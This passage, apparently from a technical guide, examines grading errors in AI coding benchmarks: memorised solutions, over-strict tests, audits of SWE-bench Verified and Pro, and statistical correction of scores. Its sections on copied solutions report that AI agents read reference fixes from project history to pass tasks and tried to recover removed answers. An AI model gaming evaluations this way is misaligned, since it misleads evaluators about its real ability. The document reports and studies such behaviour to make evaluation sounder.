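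A test writer's ability seems to matter more than its independence from the model that wrote the repair. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written valid inputs, a model's own inputs let through an average of 16.1% of its wrong repairs, while inputs from other models let through 18.7%. These results don't support the explanation that a model that misreads a release note repeats the misreading in its tests. One set of inputs from GPT-5.6-luna was the best or joint best for every model's repairs. The comparison involved only four models, and the researchers ran it after seeing the main results.

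Models are also unreliable at predicting what a program should output. In the free-form experiment, where they had to state the expected outputs themselves, their tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. If an older version of the program works, running it is a safer way to get the expected output.

### Remembered solutions

Stronger tests can't detect that an agent has memorized the reference solution, because the code it submits is correct. But passing is then poor evidence that the agent could solve a new problem. Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench are vulnerable to this kind of contamination.

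OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described a test for memorised solutions. GPT-5 received each task's description, reference solution and tests, then spent up to 15 turns trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what it had memorised. One automatic judge rated how much task-specific information each response contained, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases.

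All three models had memorized details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the issue and the fix, including line numbers, when given little more than a task's identifier.

A model can remember a fix clearly and still reproduce it incorrectly. GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition in a fix to Django's login code after seeing a fragment of the issue. OpenAI describes the model's answer as the exact reference solution, but the model put the new lines too early in the function, where they would reject a call that supplied an email address instead of a username.

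OpenAI also found signs that memory had affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly mention. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django had introduced the parameter.

These examples show that contamination exists, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where similar checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

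### Copied solutions

SWE-bench Pro had a different leak. Its containers included each software project's full record of past changes, which contained the reference solution. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an audit by the company Datacurve found that Claude models had passed some tasks by reading the solution there. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in this result. However, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same leak and a repair for it.

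Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced its version of SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the change but gives no reason, so it is unclear whether copied solutions prompted it.

The most direct countermeasure is to remove the answer from the agent's environment. Epoch AI deletes all project history from after the issue and disables network access for its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The Center for AI Safety instead hides the history until grading and blocks GitHub's addresses, but it warns that its fixes may be incomplete. Deletion is safer than hiding because agents may search for what is missing. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from a set of hard tasks and found that nearly every model still tried to recover them.

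Evaluators can also check how an agent reached its answer. On FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis allows internet access and scans each agent's log for signs that it looked up the solution. Clear cases score zero, and a language model reviews the doubtful ones. On Terminal-Bench, a language model reviews every passing attempt. An agent keeps its score there if it searches for the solution, doesn't find it, and then works out the answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of attempts that lose a pass this way, so readers can see how much copying affects each result. The reviewing model can make mistakes, so a person needs to check its decisions occasionally.

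Neither measure helps when a model has memorised the solutions, so testers need tasks it has not seen. They can write new tasks and keep them private. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of its October 2026 Intelligence Index came from evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers. Benchmark makers who publish their tasks can password-protect the files or add a distinctive string of text that lets AI developers find the files and filter them out of training data.

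Private tasks make weak tests harder to find. UTBoost and SWE-ABS could expose wrong patches only because SWE-bench's tests and many agents' answers were public. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that leaderboards publish audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If an agent does much worse on the cleaner subset, leaked answers or faulty tests probably raised its original score.

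## When tests fail correct code

A test can also reject a program that does what the user asked, because the test is too strict about how the program is written or checks behaviour that nobody requested. Suppose someone corrects the brightness program so that it returns the right table, with the brightest image first. A test that looks for a column called `mean_brightness` still fails because the program calls the column `brightness`, even though the user never chose a name. A test that requires the function to skip a damaged image may also fail, although the user didn't mention damaged images.

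Benchmarks that take their tests from real software projects are prone to both faults. The developers wrote those tests after naming their functions and deciding which problems to fix together, and an agent has no information about either decision.

### A function name that the task never mentioned

One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type annotations. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`.

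The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

OpenAI pointed out in its February 2026 audit that the name `get_annotation` appears nowhere in the task. An agent could put the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, produce the right diagram and still fail. Python would raise `ImportError: cannot import name 'get_annotation'`. Because the import is at the top of the test file, none of the file's tests would run, and the log would contain no evidence about the diagram.

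A grader that sorts failures by error type would then make a second mistake. `ImportError` is one of the four errors that Miranda-Pena and colleagues link to hallucinations, so the grader would record that the agent had used a function that pylint doesn't have. But the test's author wrote that import, not the agent, and the function exists only in the developer's fix.

The traceback, Python's list of the lines that led to an error, shows where the import was. In OpenAI's log, the failing line is in `tests/unittest_pyreverse_writer.py`. A grader should count an `ImportError` as an API hallucination only if the failing line is in code that the assistant wrote. If the line is in a hidden test, the evaluator has to find out where the missing name came from:

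| Source of the missing name | What to record |
|---|---|
| The task stated it | Real failure, because the assistant ignored an instruction |
| The project had it before the patch | Real failure, because the patch removed or renamed it |
| Only the reference solution introduced it | False alarm |

None of these is an API hallucination.

### Tests for two other bug reports

Another SWE-bench Verified task describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, then 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. In the task's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the answer should include 0 because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17.

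An agent can fix this with a short check for a remainder of zero. However, the developer's pull request resolved three bug reports, and the tests cover all three, while the task includes only one. According to the pull request, the function now also supports composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). For p = 15, the numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 4 are 2, 7, 8 and 13. An agent given only a report about a missing zero would have no reason to add this. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

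Adding the name `get_annotation` to the pylint task would make it fair without making it much easier. Adding the missing bug reports to the SymPy task would also make it fair, but it would make the task harder, so an evaluator who wants to keep the task as described has to delete the extra tests instead.

Some requirements can reasonably go unstated, such as keeping existing features working and following conventions visible in nearby code, because a maintainer would expect these of any programmer. Epoch AI still states one such requirement in its prompt, which tells models not to modify a project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might reorganise the code sensibly, update the tests to match, and then fail because the grader uses the original tests.

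### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created the Verified subset of SWE-bench to exclude unfair tasks, and three engineers reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original benchmark underestimated what models could do because some of its tasks may have been impossible to solve.

By February 2026, the best score on that subset had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault that an engineer reported. The percentages that OpenAI published correspond to these counts:

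| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict about the implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour the task doesn't describe | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other material faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total with a material fault | 82 | 59.4% |

These were tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the benchmark.

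Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have tests that reject every valid solution but are otherwise no harder than the rest. A model that can solve half of the tasks scores 40%, and 10 of its 60 failures are correct solutions that the tests rejected. A model that can solve 95% of the tasks scores 76%, and 19 of its 24 failures are correct solutions. Writing better code could raise the second model's score by only 4 more points, because no valid solution passes the 20 faulty tasks.

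False alarms can also distort comparisons with human judgement. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review AI-written patches, but assumed they would reject any that failed the tests. METR considered this reasonable because people had screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have merged some of the failed patches, the models' true merge rates were higher than METR reported, and the gap between those rates and the benchmark scores was smaller than the 24 points reported.

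### SWE-bench Pro and its safeguards

In the same February report, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed to guard against both kinds of false alarm. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe rewriting each problem statement to fill in missing information and adding a list of requirements based on what the tests check. The task also states any class or function names the tests expect. Annotators removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task. If the pylint task had gone through this process as intended, its description would have given the agent the name `get_annotation`.

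OpenAI nevertheless withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it ran an automatic filter over the 731 public tasks. The filter used each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 followed.

In one review, AI agents examined each task with access to the project, so they could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent gap in the instructions. After several passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five software engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

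| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 | Main fault is a test that checks too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% of the 731 |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% of the 731 |

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%. It also reports a 74% overlap between the reviews, but this refers to the categories of fault that the agents assigned, not to whether a task was broken. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the engineers' total is only 249. The engineers also rated severity, so the other 37 tasks may have had only minor faults.

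Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so any faults it missed are absent from both totals.

The faults fall into four categories, including the two found in the pylint and SymPy tasks. The third is a misleading task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. A task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has a worse conflict. Its tests were written when the operator for "is not one of" worked backwards, so they require the answer "false" for whether 3 is missing from a list that doesn't contain 3.

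The fourth category is low-coverage tests, which let incorrect code pass. One task from the forum software NodeBB is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. A patch that still requires an email address could therefore pass.

Because of such tests, models can pass some broken tasks, so adding 30 points to a score doesn't correct it. The best-scoring model had passed 587 of the public tasks, or 80.3%. The agents' review left only 531 sound tasks, so even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed the expected name, remembered the solution or copied it.

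### What the benchmark's makers and other auditors found

OpenAI had an interest in the audit's outcome, because its own models did badly on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on the version used by Artificial Analysis and between 64 and 84 on other tests. That interest doesn't make the audit wrong, and anyone can check its claims about the public tasks.

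Scale AI appears not to have published a reply, but its earlier writing contains part of one. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, and OpenAI audited only the 731 public ones, not the 858 that Scale AI holds back or the 276 from private companies. On its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale Labs also criticises earlier benchmarks for discarding ambiguous issues, because the remaining problems are too simple. This is fair, since real users often leave things out, and a benchmark of perfectly specified tasks wouldn't measure how an agent handles missing details. But tests for ambiguous tasks have to accept every reasonable interpretation, and the tests in the pylint and SymPy tasks accept only one.

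Others had found faults in the benchmark before OpenAI's July audit. One independent review of 100 randomly chosen public tasks, done largely with Claude, concluded that lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which are good for finding tests that fail correct code but less likely to expose tests that pass incorrect code. This may partly explain why the two reviews differ in emphasis.

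In May 2026, Datacurve published a comparison of SWE-bench Pro with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. The company drew 30 tasks at random from each, collected three attempts per task from ten model configurations, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, these were the disagreements between the judge and the tests:

| Benchmark | Correct patch rejected | Wrong patch accepted |
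|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

These figures are probably shares of all attempts, because each pair adds up to roughly the total share of attempts on which the judge and the tests disagreed. VentureBeat's wording suggests instead that the tests rejected 24% of all correct patches. If the figures are shares of all attempts, the tests rejected more than 24% of the correct patches, because some of the attempts were wrong.

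These figures can't confirm OpenAI's 30% because they count attempts, while OpenAI's figure counts tasks. A test that is too strict about a name rejects attempts that use a different name but accepts those that happen to use the expected one. The figures also count the judge's mistakes as errors in the benchmark.

Within days, Kim (2026) published an outside check, *Auditing DeepSWE*, which ran each of the 113 tasks' reference solutions against that task's tests. All 113 failed on the first run. Kim reasoned that so many unrelated tasks could not all be faulty and found that the test machine was missing a piece of software. After this was fixed, four reference solutions still failed, even when run alone. Kim didn't determine whether the cause was a broken task, an unstable test or a change in the environment. A random sample of 30 tasks has about a 29% chance of including none of these four,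 so Datacurve's low error rates are compatible with Kim's result.

Kim's check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, so there is little reason to skip it. But it can't find over-strict tests. For example, the reference solution for the pylint task passes because it contains `get_annotation`.

### Ways to accept more valid solutions

The easiest remedy is to state the names that the tests rely on, but this gives the agent part of the design. Snorkel AI, a company that makes evaluation data, reproduces a SWE-bench Pro task as an example of over-specification on the page for its *Senior SWE-Bench*. The task's instructions run to 6,008 characters and contain about 39 code symbols. Few users write requests like that, and a good score on such tasks doesn't show that an agent could have chosen the design itself.

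A better test checks only what a user can observe. For the pylint task, it would run pyreverse on a small class and check that the result contains `a : String`, whatever the internal functions were called. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch and its tests by hand, and the tests check behaviour instead of a particular implementation.

Writing tasks this way takes a lot of skilled labour. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers to write its FrontierCode benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The original 150 tasks therefore took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

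One part of their procedure is practical for a much smaller evaluation. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author writes a second valid solution that differs from the reference. If this solution fails the tests, they are too rigid. The author also writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it passes. An evaluator with twenty private tasks could ask a colleague to solve each one without seeing the tests, then investigate every failure.

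Another remedy is to adapt the tests to each solution. FrontierCode uses a language model to edit the tests, or the code around them, when a solution differs only in details such as function names. In the pylint case, the model could replace `get_annotation` in the test's import with `read_type_hint`. Senior SWE-Bench has an agent write behavioural tests for each submission, following instructions from experts.

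Adapted tests allow short, natural requests, but two agents no longer face exactly the same test, and the model that edits the test may remove a check that the code should have failed. Evaluators should therefore save every adapted test and read a sample. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading errors, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer false passes and false alarms than other leading benchmarks. It is therefore unclear how many false alarms their methods prevent.

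ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, largely avoids the problem of missing instructions by giving the agent a finished program to imitate. The agent can run the program and read its manual, but can't see its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the manual doesn't cover a case, the agent can run the program on that case to see what it does. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 tasks in the same format, with additional fairness checks. The format works only where a correct program already exists, so it doesn't test whether an agent understands a user's request.

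Reviewing existing tasks is less work than writing new ones, but having five engineers review each of 286 tasks still means 1,430 reviews. The three-person reviews of 2024 missed many of the faults that OpenAI found later. Agents cost less and can run the code, though in the July audit they marked fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did. They fell furthest behind the engineers in spotting low-coverage tests, so human reviewers could concentrate on those.

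When nobody can repair a benchmark, its publisher can at least state what its tests assume. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish such hidden requirements. For the pylint task, a one-line note that the tests import `get_annotation` would let readers discount the failures this import causes.

### The benchmarks in use by late 2026

OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro and instead asked experienced developers to write new benchmarks. Artificial Analysis switched its Coding Agent Index from SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE in June, a change The Decoder attributes to models copying solutions. It then adopted FrontierCode in October and FrontierCode 2.0 in November.

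The Decoder reports that the first replacement raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The agents had not changed, so a buyer who compared an index score from May with one from July would have mistaken the change of test for an improvement in the agents.

The index now gives equal weight to FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of questions about existing code. Artificial Analysis says Terminal-Bench 4.1 corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions. DeepSWE is still available, and the *DeepSWE v1.1* release notes describe reports that list every test's result by name. These reports can help find faulty tests, since a test that fails in nearly every otherwise successful attempt is worth checking.

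FrontierCode sometimes rejects working code on purpose. One task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch that used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and sent the other lines directly to the same output. The user would see identical text, but the patch fails because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` might affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably refuse such a patch, but the rejection is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether generated code works.

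Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, so outsiders can't check how often the tests fail correct code. Epoch AI's benchmark directory labels its *FrontierCode 1.1* entry "Not enough info".

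## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the score

An evaluator who has the tests and the answers can find out how often the grader is wrong and adjust the score. They can first submit a few answers known to be right or wrong, which quickly exposes gross faults. They can then have people review a random sample of the grader's verdicts to see how common the remaining errors are.

### Known answers

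*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests automatically written graders, describes three useless ones: a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. These checks expose all three:

1. Submit the reference solution. It must pass.
2. Submit an empty answer. It must fail.
3. Submit a solution with one deliberate fault. It must fail, and the log must show that it failed because of that fault.
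4. Submit a correct solution that works differently from the reference. It must pass.
5. Repeat each run from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.

A grader can give credit for an empty answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, as its main example. In 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the agent did not change the database. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent with 35%. A coding task has the same flaw if all its tests already pass on the original code.

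An empty answer is too easy to reject to be a good test of a grader. *Veritas* (2026) gave official graders an empty answer, correct alternatives and almost-correct answers. On 89 tasks the grader got every case right, but on 33 others it rejected the empty answer and accepted at least one almost-correct one. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) uses a plausible buggy version of each solution as a control, rather than empty patches or syntax errors, which don't resemble the mistakes agents make.

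A script can create buggy versions of a program by changing the first `>=` in a file to `>`, or `True` to `False`, as *Veritas* did. A person should confirm that the change affects the program's behavior, since the altered line may never run. If the buggy program fails because the container lacks pandas, the failure doesn't show whether the tests can catch the bug. *GameEngineBench* (2026) excludes such failures when it validates a task.

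Graders can also damage the evidence. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that reset a database, replayed the reference solution to get the expected result, and left its changes in place, so any later check would have examined the wrong data. Comparing the database before and after grading catches this.

When a grader is at fault, people tend to blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own graders, and the researchers initially attributed all but one to the model. Of these faults, 24 caused false alarms and 2 caused false passes. The imbalance may partly reflect where the researchers looked, because a surprising failure attracts more attention than a pass. In one serious false pass, the grader for a fluid-simulation task gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing and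 only evaluated formulas printed in the instructions.

The same researchers suggest treating it as a warning sign when several separately generated programs agree with each other but not with the grader. This check takes little effort and prompted three of their investigations. It doesn't prove the grader is wrong, since the programs can all reflect the same misreading of the task.

### A random sample of passes and failures

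Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 pass and 300 fail. Reviewers examine 150 random passes and 150 random failures without seeing the verdicts. The evaluator then scales their findings up to all 1,000 programs:

| Verdict | Reviewed | Correct | Wrong | Estimated correct in total | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (700) | 150 | 143 | 7 | 667 | 33 |
| Fail (300) | 150 | 29 | 121 | 58 | 242 |

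The grader rejected 58 of about 725 correct programs, a false-alarm rate of 8%. It accepted 33 of about 275 incorrect programs, a false-pass rate of 12%.

The scaling matters because the reviewers saw half of the failures but only about a fifth of the passes. Without it, the false-alarm rate would appear to be 29/172, or 17%, and the false-pass rate 7/128, or 5%.

Yu and colleagues rejected 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. The equivalent share of passes in this example is 33/700, or 5%. To convert the 20% into a false-pass rate, we would need to know how many wrong patches the original tests had caught.

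Reviewers also make mistakes. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human fixes that their projects had already merged. Two people should therefore review each program independently and answer a narrow question such as "Does it do what the user asked?", which has a clearer answer than "Would you merge it?"

### The correction formula

For the 1,000 audited programs, the table already gives the true success rate, 72.5%. A formula lets the evaluator apply the same error rates to other results without repeating the audit.

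Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *b* the false-pass rate. A correct program passes with probability 1 − *a*, and a wrong one passes with probability *b*. The observed pass rate is therefore

observed = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

Subtracting *b* and dividing gives

*p* = (observed − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it similarly in terms of sensitivity (1 − *a*) and specificity (1 − *b*).

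With *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.12, the divisor is 0.80. A model that scores 70% has a corrected score of 0.58/0.80, or 72.5%, and one that scores 62% has a corrected score of 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. The gap between them grows from 8 points to 10 because the grader's errors had shrunk every difference to 80% of its true size.

Both raw scores were too low, but a raw score can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate is *b*/(*a* + *b*), here 60%. Below that rate the raw score is too high, so a model that is right 20% of the time would score 28%.

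The formula can also produce impossible results. An observed rate of 10% would become −2.5%. A slightly negative value may be due to chance, but a large one means the error rates don't fit the data. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the divisor is zero. The grader then passes correct and wrong programs equally often, so its score can't be used to estimate how many programs are correct.

### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

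Anyone who treats *a* and *b* as exact will report too narrow an interval, a problem that Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, raised about surveys of COVID-19 infection. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

[observed(1 − observed)/*n* + *p*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] / (1 − *a* − *b*)²

where *n* is the number of graded programs, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong programs used to estimate *a* and *b*. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the error rates come from a separate review of 100 correct and 100 wrong programs. For the model that scored 70%, the 95% intervals are:

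| Score | Interval |
|---|---|
| Raw, 70% | ±2.8 points |
| Corrected, 72.5%, with *a* and *b* treated as exact | ±3.6 points |
| Corrected, 72.5%, with uncertain *a* and *b* | ±6.4 points |

Grading more programs would narrow the interval only a little, to ±5.3 points even with an unlimited number, so more reviews would help the evaluator more. When most programs are correct, as here, reviewing correct programs reduces the uncertainty most.

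Small differences on a leaderboard may be meaningless even if the grader makes no errors. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top two agents on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them. The study found no reliable difference between the agents in any of the 29 pairs it compared at the top.

### When the error rates differ between models

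The corrected gap of 10 points assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models' programs. Suppose the second model often chooses function names or libraries that the tests don't accept, so the grader's false-alarm rate on its programs is 20% instead of 8%. The second model's true success rate is then (0.62 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.12), or 73.5%. This makes it slightly better than the first model, although the correction had put it 10 points behind.

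Such differences are plausible for code. Ding and colleagues point out that an offline grader's errors occur on solutions whose packages differ from those in the reference solution, and some models choose unusual packages more often than others. The rate of false passes also varied between models in the free-form experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the same tests passed 11% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs and 48% of GPT-5.6-luna's.

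*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B in biology, but with Mistral Large as the grader, it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates moved the estimate further from the true difference, to −33.0 points (interval −49 to −19). The grader was much less reliable on Gemma's answers, for which 1 − *a* − *b* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

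The remedy is to review a random sample of each model's own answers. The evaluator can then correct each model's score separately or use prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method takes the share of the sample that reviewers accept, adds the grader's pass rate on all answers, and subtracts its pass rate on the sample. For example, if reviewers accept 72% of the sample, and the grader passes 68% of the sample and 70% of all answers, the estimate is 74%. A refined version gives the grader less weight when it is unreliable. In Fiedler's biology example, that version got the direction of the gap right but estimated it at 14.9 points, about three times its true size.

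Lee and colleagues defend the older formula because it still works if the reviewed answers come from an easier or harder set, as long as *a* and *b* stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the sets differ in this way. Sampling the reviewed answers from those the evaluator wants to score avoids this problem but requires a new review for every model.

### Rare faults and false alarms

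A grader with low error rates can still be wrong about half of what it flags. Suppose a set of responses contains 10,000 package names, of which 100 (1%) are invented. A registry lookup flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 real names, which is 99. About half of the 199 flags are false alarms, and the measured rate of invented names is about 2%, twice the true rate.

The correction is sensitive here to small errors in the false-alarm rate. Because the score now counts flags instead of passes, the formula subtracts that rate. With the true rate of 1%, (0.0199 − 0.01)/0.99 gives the right answer, 1%. If the evaluator thinks the rate is 1.5%, the result drops to 0.5%. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take a review of about 9,500 real names.

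Edwards and colleagues had the same problem with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 uninfected people.

For rare faults, checking every flag by hand is more efficient, which in the package example means checking 199 names. Missed names are harder to find. If someone reviews 300 unflagged names and finds no invented ones, the rate among unflagged names could still be about 1%. That would be nearly 100 missed names, as many as the lookup caught. To find names that someone registered later, it is better to compare each package's creation date with the date of the response.

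*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language model that reviewed transaction agents and caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. It warns that when such a reviewer reports a 0% fault rate, the true rate could be any amount higher unless people have checked some cases themselves. It also warns that error rates must be measured in the same unit as the score. For example, a false-alarm rate of 1% per package name becomes about 3% per response if each response contains three real names and the errors are independent.

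### Audits of selected tasks

An audit's result applies only to the kind of tasks the auditors selected. The 59.4% fault rate in OpenAI's February 2026 audit covers only 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16% of all 500, since the auditors did not examine the other 362. That minimum exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%, although OpenAI and Epoch AI may define a fault differently.

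Reviewing a random sample of the remaining 362 tasks would complete the estimate. If reviewers found faults in 5 of 100 sampled tasks, for example, about 18 of the 362 would be faulty. The total would then be about 100 tasks, or 20% of the benchmark.

The choice of which results to review also affects which errors an audit can find. An audit of failures alone can reveal false alarms but not false passes, and the reverse is true of an audit of passes alone. If auditors look first at one model's results, they will mainly correct the errors that affect that model.

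### Circular validation

A checker's measured accuracy means little if the labels used to test it come from the checker's own method. If a checker flags every name that returns 404 from PyPI, and the evaluator labels names as invented by the same rule, the checker will score 100% even if that rule wrongly treats `cv2` as an invented package.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* compares its detector with a baseline that uses the same registry lookup as the labels, so the researchers call the baseline a "degenerate upper bound" instead of a real competitor. They also report that their detector raised every flag the baseline raised, plus ten more, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.002). But their detector consists of the registry check plus extra rules, so it could only add flags, and adding ten at random would have produced the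 same *p*-value.

To find the grader's errors, a reviewer needs evidence the grader didn't use. For registry-based graders, the reviewer can open the package's page, install the package in a sandbox and check whether it provides the imported name. For test-based graders, the reviewer can run the program on new inputs and compare the output with the request, instead of rereading the tests. Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the grader's.

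### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of programs by hand is expensive, so many evaluators use a language model instead. The best results come from model reviewers that can run the code. Guan and colleagues built one with Claude Opus 4.5. It reads the patch and the reference solution, runs tests and sometimes writes its own. It agreed with human annotators on 95.6% of 113 code changes and 96.9% of 489 complete tasks.

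People also judged 371 cases in which this reviewer disagreed with an ordinary grading script, siding with the reviewer in 98.6% and with the script in 0.5%. The script's mistakes included rejecting valid alternatives (36%), breaking down during evaluation (33%) and accepting superficial fixes (27%). The 98.6% doesn't measure overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out every case in which the reviewer and the script made the same mistake.

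A poor reviewer can still show high agreement if most answers have the same label. No agent completed more than 14% of the full tasks perfectly, so a reviewer that rejected everything would be right at least 86% of the time about whether a submission was perfect. Reporting false-alarm and false-pass rates separately would reveal this. The reviewer also depended on the reference solution, without which the scores it gave from reading the code rose by 18.4 points.

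Agreement between two runs of a model is even weaker evidence that its judgments are correct. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna audit the hidden checks for their 73 tasks twice. The two audits agreed on 91% of items, and together they flagged the checks for 20 tasks as too strict. Three people then reviewed the checks for 40 tasks, including 11 of those 20, and upheld none of the 11 objections, so the model had mostly repeated the same mistakes. A majority of the reviewers did find one task's check too strict, but the model had not raised that objection. One reviewer was the study's first author. With only 11 cases, up to about 24% of such objections could still be valid.

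Humans therefore need to check a model reviewer's accuracy, and sometimes their labels alone are more useful than the model's corrected score. Lee and colleagues compared a corrected model score with the average of the same number of human labels. If a reviewer is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise. At 85%, the corrected score helps only when about half of the answers are correct. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

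### What a report has to state

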